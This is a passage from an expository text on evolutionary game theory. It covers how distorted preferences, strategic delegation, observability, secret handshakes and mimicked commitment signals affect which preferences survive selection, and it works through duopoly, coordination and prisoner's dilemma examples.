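| Profits | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two profit maximisers | 16 each | 16 each |
| Best distortion against a maximiser | 18, rival gets 9 ($t=3$) | 18, rival gets 25 ($t=-3$) |
| Both objectives evolve | 11.52 each ($t=2.4$) | 32 each ($t=-4$) |

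When both firms' objectives evolve under price competition, each firm ends up charging 8 and profits double. Selection for higher profit therefore benefits firms in this market but hurts them in the other, with the opposite effect on buyers.

In the price column, the rival earns 25, so the soft firm helps its rival more than itself. Softness can still spread in a large population, where most profit maximisers meet one another and still earn 16. If there were only two firms and the poorer one went bankrupt, softness would be a losing trait.

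The surviving distortion also depends on which trait varies among agents. In the quantity game with $k=\tfrac14$, if firms differ in how much they like selling, the population settles on a bonus of about 0.17 per unit. If they differ instead in the weight they put on each other's profit, Heifetz and colleagues show that the population settles on a weight of $-k/(2+k)$, which here is $-\tfrac19$, a mild spite. With $k=-\tfrac14$, where each firm's output raises the other's price, the weight is $\tfrac17$, a mild altruism.

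### Hiring someone with other goals

A firm's owner can create a distorted objective without evolution by hiring a manager and rewarding sales. John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) and Steven Sklivas (1987) modelled this idea, known as strategic delegation, which means letting an agent with a different objective act on one's behalf to influence rivals. In their models, owners first choose how to pay their managers, and managers then compete in the product market. According to Meccheri and Fanti's (2012) summary, when firms compete in quantities, owners reward both profits and sales to make their managers more aggressive.

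The mathematics is the same as in the evolving duopoly. An owner who pays for profit plus $t$ per unit gives the manager firm 1's distorted objective, and the owner's profit depends on the two bonuses just as material payoff depended on the two types. Owners who choose their bonuses at the same time therefore both choose 2.4, and each would earn more if the other paid no bonus. Paying for revenue has the same effect. If production costs $c$ per unit and the manager's pay puts weight $w$ on revenue and $1-w$ on profit, the manager behaves as if maximising profit plus $wc$ per unit, because the manager's pay does not reflect part of the cost.

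Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem extends the delegation results from particular models to almost all smooth games. In these games, a player could gain by hiring someone whose preferences differ from the player's own. Evolution can favour a distorted objective without anyone understanding why it works, but an owner who offers a sales bonus has worked out its effect on the rival and is pursuing profit. A market full of sales-minded managers is therefore poor evidence against Friedman, because profit maximisers may have hired them.

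Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested whether owners discover the sales bonus. Seventy-two students in Berlin played owners and managers over 15 "years". The price was $60-q_1-q_2$ and production cost nothing, so the market was a scaled-up copy of the duopoly above. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus of 12 per unit, the equilibrium value. All four participants in a market saw both owners' contracts before the managers picked outputs of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

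If managers play the equilibrium, each owner gets 400 points when both pay for profit and 290 when both pay the bonus. If only one pays the bonus, that owner gets 450 and the other gets 260. The bonus should therefore be the better choice whichever contract the other owner offers. Apart from rounding, these payoffs are the profits in the earlier table multiplied by 25.

Owners seldom offered the bonus. They did so in 17.8 per cent of cases when the same firms faced each other throughout and managers set output four times a year. When firms changed opponents every year, the figure was 16.1 per cent, and no owner offered the bonus in the last five years. When firms changed opponents every year and managers set output only once a year, it was 26.7 per cent.

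Huck and colleagues found that the managers' behaviour explained the owners' preference for the profit contract better than cooperation between owners did. They note that cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually declines with experience, whereas the profit contract became more popular in the two versions with four decisions a year. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have produced 28 and the other 16. Instead, managers with a bonus produced between 23.9 and 26.3 on average, depending on the version, and those without one produced between 20.6 and 23.0. In the version with fixed opponents, an owner who alone paid the bonus earned 293 points on average instead of 450. Given how managers behaved, paying for profit was the better choice in every version, whichever contract the other owner picked.

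The payoff tables in an earlier version of the study, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, show how much a manager without a bonus loses by keeping output high. When a rival with a bonus produces 28, the manager earns 33 points by producing 16 and 26 by producing 24. Producing 24 instead of 16 also lowers the rival's earnings from 67 to 38. The manager thus gives up 7 points, and the rival, who has the better contract, loses 29. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers did this because they disliked earning less than their rivals.

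Like the avengers in the bargaining games, these managers brought a commitment of their own into the laboratory, and the commitment that owners bought gained them little against it. This suggests that a taste for selling would have trouble becoming established among people who resent it. It does not refute the theorem, which concerns the first gain from a distortion against a rival who maximises material payoff. The design also allowed only one size of bonus, so the experiment could not test whether managers would have tolerated a smaller one.

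Delegation also helped proposers in another experiment, though for a different reason. Huck and colleagues report that Fershtman and Uri Gneezy (2001) let players in the ultimatum game act through a delegate, and that proposers who did so earned significantly more. Responders may have been less willing to reject a low offer because a rejection would also hurt the delegate, who had only passed the offer on.

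### Games without a gain

Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, had already examined when the indirect effect vanishes in symmetric two-player games. They found that payoff maximisation can be evolutionarily stable only if the other player's behaviour has no marginal effect on the agent's success, or if the agent's type has no effect on the other player's behaviour. Heifetz and colleagues credit them with this condition and prove that it almost never holds.

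A monopolist gains nothing from a distorted objective because it has no rival to influence. If it faces the price $12-q$ and values each unit it sells by an extra $t$, it earns $36-t^2/4$, so any distortion lowers its profit. The same is true of a firm in a price-taking market, where each seller is too small to affect the price or other sellers' plans. A wheat farmer who loves growing wheat grows too much of it, and no other farmer cuts back in response.

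Friedman's argument is safest in such markets, but having many competitors is not enough to create one. If ten firms choose quantities in the market where price is 12 minus total output, and all of them maximise profit, each earns 1.19. If one of them adds a bonus of 5.4 per unit to its objective and the others know it, that firm produces 6 units and earns 3.6, while each of the others earns 0.36. The sales-minded firm gains proportionally more than it did in the duopoly because nine rivals cut their output in response. Profit maximisers are protected in wheat farming because no farmer could supply half the market.

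A player can also greatly affect a rival's payoff without changing the rival's behaviour. If a factory's smoke harms its neighbour without affecting how much the neighbour wants to produce, the neighbour's output will be the same whether the factory's owner is greedy, spiteful or kind.

Güth and Peleg illustrate their condition with two sellers of goods that people use together. Each sets a price $s_i$ and sells $1-s_i-\alpha s_j$ units, where $\alpha$ measures how closely the goods are linked. Sellers may care about the pollution their production causes, which lowers the value they put on each sale by $m$, although only profit counts for their survival. Payoff maximisation, $m=0$, can be stable only if $\alpha=0$, when the sellers are two separate monopolists. Solving their model for the stable value gives

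$$m=\frac{\alpha^2}{4+2\alpha-\alpha^2},$$

which is positive whenever the goods are linked. A seller who dislikes polluting charges more, the other seller lowers its price to keep customers, and the lower price helps the seller with the conscience. The effect is small, however. Even at $\alpha=0.4$, the stable concern is worth only 0.034 per unit, when each good sells for a little over 0.4.

In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, rivals matter and react and a distortion still brings nothing. Let $(x_1^*,x_2^*)$ be a pure equilibrium between two payoff maximisers, and suppose a distorted agent 1 plays $y_1$ against a maximiser whose best reply is $y_2$. Then

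$$\pi_1(y_1,y_2)\;\le\;\pi_1(y_1,x_2^*)\;\le\;\pi_1(x_1^*,x_2^*).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the maximiser's best reply minimises agent 1's payoff, and so leaves agent 1 with no more than $x_2^*$ would. The right-hand one holds because $x_1^*$ is agent 1's best reply to $x_2^*$. A distorted newcomer among maximisers can therefore match their payoff but not exceed it, so commitment brings no advantage here.

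Zero-sum games have measure zero among all games, since even a slight common interest makes a game non-zero-sum. They can still be common in life, because the games people play, such as chess or dividing a fixed sum of money, are not drawn at random from the space of smooth functions. "Almost every" in the theorem refers to that space, so how often a distorted objective benefits an agent in practice depends on which interactions agents have.

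### What the proof takes for granted

The argument relies on small changes, so it applies only when actions can change by small amounts. When agents have only a few options, a slight distortion usually has no effect. For example, a taste for revenge may be too weak to make anyone fight. Large distortions can still raise an agent's payoff in such games, as they did for the avengers and the hawk and dove fighters, but proving this takes a different method.

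The equilibrium must also lie in the interior of the range of possible actions. Suppose each firm in the quantity duopoly has a factory that can make at most 3 units. Both would like to produce 4.5, so both run at capacity and earn 18. A taste for selling cannot raise their output, and only a distaste stronger than 3 per unit would lower it. Firms with any taste for selling, or a distaste of up to 3 per unit, therefore earn the same as profit maximisers, and selection favours none of them over the others.

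Another difficulty arises in games with many equilibria close together, such as infinitely repeated games, where a small distortion could shift play to any of several neighbouring equilibria, some better for the distorted agent and some worse. Heifetz and colleagues regard this as a failure of prediction, since the theory no longer determines what anyone will earn, and not as evidence that selection favours payoff maximisers.

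The most demanding assumption is that agents see each other's types, though they may not need to in a long encounter. Suppose firm 1 in the quantity duopoly has $t=3$ and the two firms take turns responding to each other's last output, starting from 4 units. Firm 1 produces 5.5, firm 2 answers with 3.25, firm 1 moves to 5.875 and firm 2 to 3.06. They soon reach 6 and 3, although firm 2 does not know that firm 1 likes selling. Strangers who meet only once cannot adjust in this way. Güth and Peleg conclude that payoff maximisation is the stable objective when types are private and agents cannot signal them, whereas Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which distortions persist when agents observe types with some noise.

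## Which preferences survive when others can see them, cannot see them, or see them sometimes?

Only efficient outcomes are stable if agents always see one another's preferences and any preference can arise. If preferences are never visible, only Nash equilibria of the material game are stable, and no type can earn more than a payoff maximiser. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya derived both results from one model in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which also covers agents who sometimes see each other's preferences.

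In the model, agents from one large population meet in random pairs and play a symmetric game with a finite number of actions. An agent's type is its utility function, which can assign any numbers to the outcomes of the game. Before acting, each agent learns the other's type with probability $p$, the observability. Otherwise it knows only how common each type is. The two agents learn each other's types independently, and neither knows whether the other has learned its type. Each then does what its own preferences favour, given what it knows, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium of the game with this information.

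A population is stable if all its types earn the same average material payoff and a small group of newcomers, all of one other type, cannot upset it. The incumbents must be able to go on behaving almost as before, and no incumbent type may earn less than the newcomers in any equilibrium between the two groups.

The definition of stability allows newcomers to stay if they earn exactly as much as incumbents. It has to, because when every preference is possible, some newcomer will always behave just as the incumbents do. The theory therefore mostly identifies stable outcomes, and only occasionally a single surviving preference.

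### When everyone can see

Consider a coordination game with these material payoffs to the agent choosing the row:

| Own choice | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 |

Suppose everyone plays B and earns 2. Nobody gains by switching to A alone, which would earn 0. Then a few newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes arrive. Any action is optimal by their own preferences, so they can play B against incumbents and A against one another. The incumbents still face B and have no reason to change. They earn 2 from everybody, while the newcomers earn 2 from incumbents and 6 from each other, so the newcomers become more common.

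This is called the secret handshake. Mutants recognise and cooperate with each other, but treat incumbents as incumbents treat one another. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, trace the idea to Arthur Robson, who showed in 1990 that such mutants can upset any inefficient evolutionarily stable strategy. In Robson's setting, agents inherit strategies, and mutants need a signal to recognise each other. When preferences are visible, they serve as that signal.

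The argument works in any symmetric game. The newcomers do whatever incumbents do when they meet incumbents, and when they meet each other they use the strategy that gives the highest payoff if both players use it. If the incumbents were getting less than that payoff, the newcomers overtake them.

The same conclusion holds when a population contains several types. An indifferent newcomer can behave towards each incumbent like whichever type earns the most against that incumbent. In a stable population, every type must therefore give all its partners the same payoff it gives its own type. That payoff is at most the efficient one, because two agents of the same type use the same strategy against each other. If it is lower, newcomers can use the handshake to invade.

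This notion of efficiency ignores outcomes in which the two players do different things. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* points out that it suits a model in which all newcomers belong to one type, and that newcomers of several types could do better. Suppose two people earn 1 each if they take different jobs and nothing if they take the same one. Newcomers of a single type can do no better among themselves than toss coins, which earns each one half on average. With two types in equal numbers, newcomers can still toss coins when they meet their own type, but when the types meet, one can always take the first job and the other the second. This raises their average to three-quarters. An outcome that withstands any single type of newcomer may therefore not withstand two types that arrive together.

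An efficient outcome is stable if it is also a strict equilibrium, but incumbents may need to be more stubborn than payoff maximisers to protect it. Suppose two people share a 10-slice cake, and each demands 3, 5 or 7 slices. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The equal split is efficient, and it is a strict equilibrium because someone facing a demand for 5 does worse by asking for 3 or 7. But a population of payoff maximisers cannot sustain it against a newcomer who visibly always demands 7. Each of them would rather have 3 slices than none, so they demand 3 and the newcomer gets 7.

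When incumbents insist on 5 regardless of whom they face, they and a greedy newcomer both get nothing. But newcomers are rare, so the greedy newcomer loses 5 in nearly every encounter, while an incumbent loses 5 only occasionally. A newcomer who asks incumbents for 5 does no better than they do, because newcomers of its kind cannot average more than 5 when they divide a cake of 10 with each other. The equal split is therefore stable, but its stability depends on incumbents who insist on a fixed share.

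### Cooperation at full observability

The efficient outcome in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium between payoff maximisers. Take these payoffs:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

At $p=1$, cooperation can be stable, but only with one peculiar type. Each type has a threshold $c$, the lowest probability of the other player cooperating at which it will cooperate itself. An unconditional cooperator has $c=0$, while a more cautious type might have $c=0.8$.

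Suppose everybody cooperates and some of the incumbents have $c=0.8$. An indifferent newcomer can defect against these incumbents one time in five, and they will still cooperate. The newcomer earns $0.8\times3+0.2\times4=3.2$ from each of them. It cooperates with everyone else and earns 3. It therefore does better than the incumbents, and the same strategy works against any type whose $c$ is below 1.

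Only a type with $c=1$ cannot be exploited by newcomers. It is willing to cooperate only with someone who is certain to cooperate, and even then it is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Newcomers who defect even occasionally against such incumbents meet defection and earn at most 1. Newcomers who always cooperate with them earn at most 3, whether matched with incumbents or with each other. So cooperation is stable when every incumbent is of this type.

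A slightly greedier type would defect against cooperators, and a slightly more generous one would tolerate some cheating. At any $p$ below 1, even this type cannot sustain cooperation, because incumbents sometimes meet opponents whose preferences they cannot see. Once habitual defectors have arrived, however few, such an opponent no longer cooperates with certainty, so the incumbents defect whenever they cannot see an opponent's preferences.

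An incumbent who recognises another incumbent therefore cannot rely on it to cooperate, because the other may not have recognised it. So it defects too, and cooperation collapses. Incumbents with $c$ below 1 would react less sharply to a few defectors, but newcomers who recognise them some of the time could still exploit them by defecting on those occasions, as long as the defection stays within the limit the incumbents tolerate. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore stable only at $p=1$.

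### When nobody can see

At $p=0$, no agent can respond to another's type, which rules out both the handshake and the commitment effect. Everyone faces the same mix of actions. If that mix is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, some action earns more than the average. Newcomers who prefer that action do better than the incumbents. Nobody reacts to them, because they are rare and look like everybody else. So a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs.

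A strict equilibrium is always stable at $p=0$. If payoff maximisers play it, a newcomer who does anything else earns less than they do in almost every encounter. Both players choosing A and both choosing B are therefore stable in the coordination game, and mutual defection is the only stable outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier version of their paper, Dekel and colleagues found that stability at $p=0$ coincides with neutral stability, a weaker form of the Maynard Smith and Price test that requires only that newcomers earn no more than incumbents. Inherited preferences therefore lead to the same outcomes as inherited strategies when types are hidden.

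Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, proved that selection on the payoffs of chosen actions makes a population's aggregate play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, though the equilibrium need not describe any individual's play. Under weak additional assumptions, the equilibrium is also perfect, meaning it holds up when players occasionally choose by mistake.

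In the hawk and dove game described at the start, for instance, payoff maximisers play hawk two times in three and earn 2/3. A population in which two-thirds of the members love fighting and the rest hate it produces the same mix of hawks and doves. Each member again earns 2/3, and a payoff maximiser who joined them would earn no more. Friedman's claim that agents end up behaving "as if" they maximised would be true of this population, although none of its members tries to maximise its payoff.

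Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for societies that split into subgroups to interact. They studied payoff-monotonic selection in a very general model with hidden types. They found that if the society forms a large number of subgroups, payoff maximisers are locally stable in essentially any standard environment and globally stable in many of them.

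The duopoly from the previous section gives an idea of why the number of subgroups matters. Let $2M$ firms compete in $M$ separate pairs. One of them values each sale at an extra $t$, and the others suspect nothing and produce 4 units each. The sales lover produces $4+t/2$ and earns $16-t^2/4$. Its rival earns $16-2t$, and all the firms in other pairs earn 16. If there is only one pair, the sales lover comes out ahead of its rival for any $t$ below 8, because it hurts the rival more than itself. If there are several, it beats the average profit maximiser only when

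$$t<\frac{8}{2M-1}.$$

The limit is 0.42 with ten pairs and 0.04 with a hundred. The avengers in Huck and Oechssler's small groups survived in the same way, by making a few rivals poorer than themselves. That advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of groups in the society grows.

### When agents see some of the time

Return to the coordination game with everyone playing B, and let newcomers recognise each other with probability $p$. They play A when they recognise one of their own and B in all other cases. When two of them meet, each earns on average

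$$6p^2+0\cdot p(1-p)+5(1-p)p+2(1-p)^2=2+p+3p^2.$$

The first term covers encounters in which both agents recognise each other. In the second, only the agent recognises the other, so it plays A against B and gets 0. In the third, only the other recognises the agent, which gets 5. In the last, neither recognises the other. Incumbents earn 2 against everyone, and newcomers earn 2 against incumbents. Newcomers earn $2+p+3p^2$ against each other, which exceeds 2 for any positive $p$, so universal B is stable only at $p=0$.

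At low $p$ two newcomers rarely both play A, so their advantage has to come from one-sided recognition. The newcomer who recognises the other loses 2 by playing A, and the other gains 3. Each is equally often in either position, so both gain on average. If B earned 3 against A instead of 5, the loss from one-sided recognition would exceed the gain, and the handshake would be an advantage only at $p$ above one fifth.

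Payoff maximisers would not play this way at low $p$. An agent who has recognised the other expects $6p$ from A and $2+3p$ from B, so A gives the higher expected payoff only if $p$ is above two-thirds. Below that, the newcomers succeed only if they are indifferent or like A for its own sake, because each of them takes a small loss that benefits the other.

The advantage can also be tiny. At $p=0.01$, two newcomers earn 2.0103 from each other. If newcomers make up one per cent of the population, they average about 0.0001 more than the incumbents. Any advantage counts under the definition of stability, but in a real population chance could easily wipe out one this small.

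The handshake also undermines mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Newcomers who defect against everyone except those they recognise as their own earn

$$3p^2+4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+2p$$

from each other, against 1 for the incumbents. Tu and Juang give an example of the same kind, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the material game and yet is unstable for any positive probability of recognition. Since cooperation fails at any $p$ below 1, neither outcome is stable in between:

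| Everyone's choice | $p=0$ | $p$ between 0 and 1 | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coordination game) | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| B (coordination game) | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Cooperate (prisoner's dilemma) | Unstable | Unstable | Stable |
| Defect (prisoner's dilemma) | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |

The only outcome that is stable throughout is both efficient and a strict equilibrium.

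Occasional recognition is also enough for the commitment effect when actions can vary by small amounts. Suppose the two firms in the duopoly see each other's objectives in a share $p$ of their encounters, and both know when they do. In those encounters, a firm that values each sale at $t$ earns $16+4t/3-2t^2/9$ against a profit maximiser, as before. In the others it earns $16-t^2/4$. On average its best value of $t$ and the resulting gain in profit are

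$$t=\frac{24p}{9-p},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{16p^2}{9-p}.$$

If firms see each other's objectives only a tenth of the time, the best value falls from 3 to 0.27 and the gain falls from 2 to 0.018, which is tiny but still positive. The avenger needed first movers to recognise it more than half the time, because a small distortion was not enough for it.

### When agents can be mistaken

Agents in the model so far either see the other player's type correctly or see nothing. *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) argued that this assumption makes strict equilibria fragile at low $p$. The published version, *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017), showed that all strict equilibria are stable when signals about the other player's preferences are almost uninformative, however often agents receive the signals.

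A variant of the coordination game illustrates how errors can have this effect. Let agents receive a signal with probability $p$. With probability $a$ the signal shows the partner's true type, and otherwise it shows the type of someone picked at random from the population. A rare newcomer whose signal indicates another newcomer is then right with a probability of about $a$. If it plays A, it may be giving up 2 units to an incumbent, who will play B and offer nothing in return. When newcomers make up a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population, they earn more than incumbents by about

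$$\varepsilon p\,(3a-2+3pa^2).$$

At very low $p$, the handshake succeeds only if signals are right more than two-thirds of the time. At $p=1$, the threshold falls to about 46 per cent. Below that, the handshake fails at any $p$, and these newcomers cannot displace incumbents who play B. So a low chance of seeing someone's preferences correctly, with no signal otherwise, is quite different from frequent but unreliable signals.

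In that example, false alarms become less frequent as newcomers become rarer, because random signals seldom show a rare type. Suppose instead that newcomers always recognise each other but mistake one incumbent in a hundred for a newcomer, however few newcomers there are. Each encounter with an incumbent lowers their payoff by 0.02 on average, and each encounter with another newcomer raises it by 4. They break even only when they make up about half a per cent of the population, so a single newcomer, or a handful in a large population, would die out.

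Observation errors matter less in the example by Heifetz and colleagues, where distorted preferences survive them. The game is a duopoly like the earlier one, and firms differ in how much they overvalue or undervalue the return on their own output. Each firm sees the other's distortion plus a random error that never exceeds some limit $r$. Under any regular payoff-monotonic selection, the population does not converge to payoff maximisers. When the initial distortions lie in a large enough bounded range, it settles on the same non-zero distortion as under perfect observation.

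Because the error is limited, some signals rule out a payoff maximiser. If errors never exceed 0.5, a firm whose taste for selling is 3 always produces a signal between 2.5 and 3.5, and a profit maximiser never produces one above 0.5. The rival can therefore tell that the first firm has a taste for selling, though it may not know exactly how strong the taste is. If the noise is so large that signals carry no information, the example becomes the case of hidden types, in which payoff maximisation is stable.

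Heifetz and colleagues could not extend their general theorem to noisy observation. Games of this kind typically have a continuum of equilibria, which causes the same difficulty as in repeated games. Their example avoids this difficulty because it has a unique equilibrium for every mix of types.

An older result about commitment also shows why limited errors matter. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly chooses its output before firm 2. If firm 2 sees the choice clearly, firm 1 produces 6 units, firm 2 responds with 3, and firm 1 earns 18.

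Now suppose firm 2 observes firm 1's output with a small error, so that it could observe any output whatever firm 1 produces. If firm 2 expected 6 units, it would attribute any other observation to error and still produce 3. Firm 1 could then earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 units, so it would not produce 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both firms to produce 4, as they would if firm 2 observed nothing.

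Bagwell's result depends on the restriction to equilibria without randomisation. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that is close to the first-mover outcome when the noise is small. When the first mover randomises, the second mover has a reason to attend to what it observes. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to more players. In almost every such game, equilibria with a little noise come close to at least one outcome of the version without noise, although it may not be the outcome the first mover would have preferred.

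People seem not to ignore good but imperfect information the way Bagwell's equilibrium requires. In an experiment, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* compared four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

While an evolving population contains several types, agents have reason to take signals seriously. But if selection has made nearly everyone alike, an observer who sees an unusual signal may again blame error. A rare agent with a distorted objective then gets no response, so the distortion only lowers its payoff. In the example by Heifetz and colleagues, this cannot happen to a firm with a large enough distortion, because no error could explain its signals. Whether distortions survive noise therefore depends both on the average size of the errors and on whether anything could convince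 an observer that it faces a rare type.

### One family of preferences or all of them

Dekel and colleagues allow every possible preference in their theorem about efficient outcomes, whereas firms in the duopoly could vary only in their taste for selling. Selection could therefore reduce both firms' profits from 16 to 11.52 without contradicting the theorem, even though observability is perfect in both cases.

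A handshake in that duopoly would require newcomers to produce 4.8 units against incumbents, as incumbents do against each other, and 3 units against one another. They would then earn 11.52 against incumbents and 18 against each other. No fixed taste for selling produces both outputs. A firm needs a distaste for selling of 3 per unit to produce 3 units against its own kind. With that distaste, it would produce only 1.2 units against an incumbent, which would produce 6.6, and it would earn 5.04 instead of 11.52.

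So selection can leave a population worse off than payoff maximisers when the available preferences vary along a single scale, even though a richer set of preferences would let newcomers escape that outcome. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes the same point about earlier models, whose restricted sets of preferences exclude the strategies that could invade inefficient populations. It adds that those models leave out agents who commit to an action whatever they believe about the other player. If a model includes such agents, maximising a utility function that includes concern for others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

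A model in which preferences vary along a single parameter is better when firms differ only in the size of their sales bonus, or animals only in how readily they become angry. A model that allows any preference is better over long periods, when new kinds of preference have time to appear. Even then, "unstable" means only that some possible newcomers could upset an outcome in some equilibrium, not that they will appear or that play will settle on the equilibrium that favours them.

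How much this matters varies between games. The proof uses an indifferent newcomer for convenience, but at full observability an ordinary payoff maximiser can also perform the handshake in the coordination game, as long as it can be told apart from incumbents. Its best reply is B to incumbents who play B, and A to another newcomer who plays A. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoff maximisers always defect, so mutation or imitation has to produce newcomers with a more specific preference, one that makes them willing to cooperate with their own kind and defect against others.

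### What the model leaves open

Some games have no stable outcome, even at $p=1$. Suppose two people share a chore that only one needs to do. If one works while the other rests, the worker gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both work or both rest, both get 0. When each rests with probability $z$, each gets $4z(1-z)$ on average, which is highest at $z=\tfrac12$, where it equals 1. The efficient outcome is therefore for each to decide by tossing their own coin.

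Agents who maximise expected utility toss a coin only when they are indifferent between the two actions, so an incumbent who is willing to toss a coin against a coin-tosser is just as willing to work every time. Suppose a newcomer also tosses a coin, and incumbents always work when they meet it. This is an equilibrium in which the newcomer averages 1.5 while the incumbents still get 1 from each other. The efficient outcome is therefore not stable, and the handshake makes every other outcome unstable too, so the theory does not predict where selection leads in such games. Agents who strictly preferred tossing a coin to either action would solve the problem, but expected-utility maximisers cannot have such a preference.

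Tu and Juang extended the model to players with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, who come from separate populations with different actions and payoffs. Here "efficient" means that nobody can earn more without someone else earning less. With two populations, an efficient strict equilibrium is stable at every $p$, much as in the original model. With three or more, it may be unstable even at $p=1$, because newcomers in different populations can make up in some matches for what they lose in others. Tu and Juang also found that the efficiency requirement weakens when observability falls slightly below $p=1$. An outcome may then be stable even if a change could benefit some players without hurting the rest, as long as no change would make everybody strictly better off.

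According to Tu and Juang, Larry Samuelson criticised the indirect approach in 2001 as incomplete because its models admitted only a few preferences and relied on perfect observation. Dekel and colleagues removed the first restriction and relaxed the second, but the larger gap remains, because they treat $p$ as a given number that is the same for every type. An avenger benefits when others know its type, while a defector among conditional cooperators benefits when they do not. Selection would therefore act on how visible agents are as well as on what they want, and the model does not determine what level of observability would result.

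## What stops an impostor from showing a commitment it does not have?

Nothing in the models so far stops an impostor. It gets the same good treatment as the agents whose signs it copies, but it can then choose whichever action gives it the highest payoff, so it does at least as well as they do and usually better. As impostors become more common, other agents learn less from the sign, until they stop responding to it and the commitment effect disappears.

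In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, Samuelson (2004) explained that he left the indirect approach out of a lecture on evolution and economics because of the impostor problem. He argued that whenever the surviving preferences differ from material payoffs, an agent would do better to mimic those preferences "while actually having material preferences". He thought a proper model would let the signs of an agent's preferences evolve along with the preferences themselves, and that the approach's results could then no longer be relied on.

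The usual answer is that feelings show in the face, as when the lips tighten or the eyes flash. In a 2011 survey, which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* quotes at length, Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson replied that such signals and their connection to feelings also evolved, and that mimicry is common among animals. They considered the indirect approach incomplete until its models included the evolution of signals and of reactions to them.

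### False promises and false threats

A mimic's gain depends on what it copies. An agent that mimics honesty in the trust game does as well as an exploiter whose type is hidden. With $s=0.4$ and $r=0.8$, the mimic earns 1 from each deal, while an honest agent earns 0.8. This lasts until mimics make up more than half of the agents that look honest, at which point first movers stop trusting anyone.

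A mimic of anger gains much less. It does better than a real avenger only when a first mover takes anyway, because it then yields and gets 1, while the avenger fights and gets nothing. If 5 per cent of first movers take from everyone, mimics average 1.95 and avengers 1.90. First movers go on sharing until more than two-thirds of the angry-looking responders would yield, so false anger can spread a long way before it changes what they do. Nothing stops it from passing that threshold. First movers then take from everyone who looks angry, and the remaining avengers die out.

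### Signs that wear out

Whether mimics ruin a sign also depends on the game. Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which introduced the secret handshake, covers both possibilities. In a coordination game, a mimic has nothing to gain. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that shows the sign and then plays B against newcomers who play A gets 5, but it would get 6 by playing A. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Robson found that the better outcome can arise but cannot last.

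The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why when it has three types of player. Plain defectors do not show the sign and always defect. Handshakers show the sign, cooperate with anyone else who shows it and defect against the rest. Mimics show the sign but always defect.

| Own type | Other is a plain defector | Other is a handshaker | Other is a mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
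| Handshaker | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mimic | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If handshakers make up a share $h$ of the population and mimics a share $m$, handshakers earn $1+2h-m$ on average and mimics earn $1+3h$, so mimics always earn $h+m$ more. When mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, even plain defectors earn more than handshakers. In the end everybody defects, and many still show a sign that no longer benefits them. Cooperation can return only with a new sign, which new mimics can also copy.

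A sign that lowers its sender's payoff can come back into use after mimics have copied it. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya gave mutants such a sign. If, for example, sending it lowers the payoff by 0.1, then once the handshakers have gone, mimics earn 0.1 less than plain defectors, who replace them, and the sign becomes rare. Later handshakers can then use it again, although they must make up more than 5 per cent of the population for their gains from cooperation to outweigh the lost 0.1. In the published version, cooperation is intermittent, but it still occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare.

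### Making the sign expensive or hard to fake

Robert Frank replied in *Passions within Reason* that a sign can survive among rivals if it is hard to fake. He borrowed the idea from biology. A small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one, so a deep croak is good evidence of size. For emotions, he pointed to facial muscles that few people can move at will.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A toad's size physically limits its voice, whereas only the nervous system connects anger with an angry face, and a mutation could loosen that connection. The reply is incomplete without a reason why such a mutation would reduce fitness. One possibility is that being angry is the easiest way to look angry, since an impostor has to control its face while staying calm.

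A sign can also be good evidence because displaying it lowers an agent's payoff, but this does not work in a single deal if the reduction is the same for everyone. In the trust game, winning a first mover's trust raises an honest agent's payoff by 0.4 (from 0.4 to 0.8) and an exploiter's by 0.6 (from 0.4 to 1). If an honest agent would gain by displaying the sign to win trust, an exploiter would gain more.

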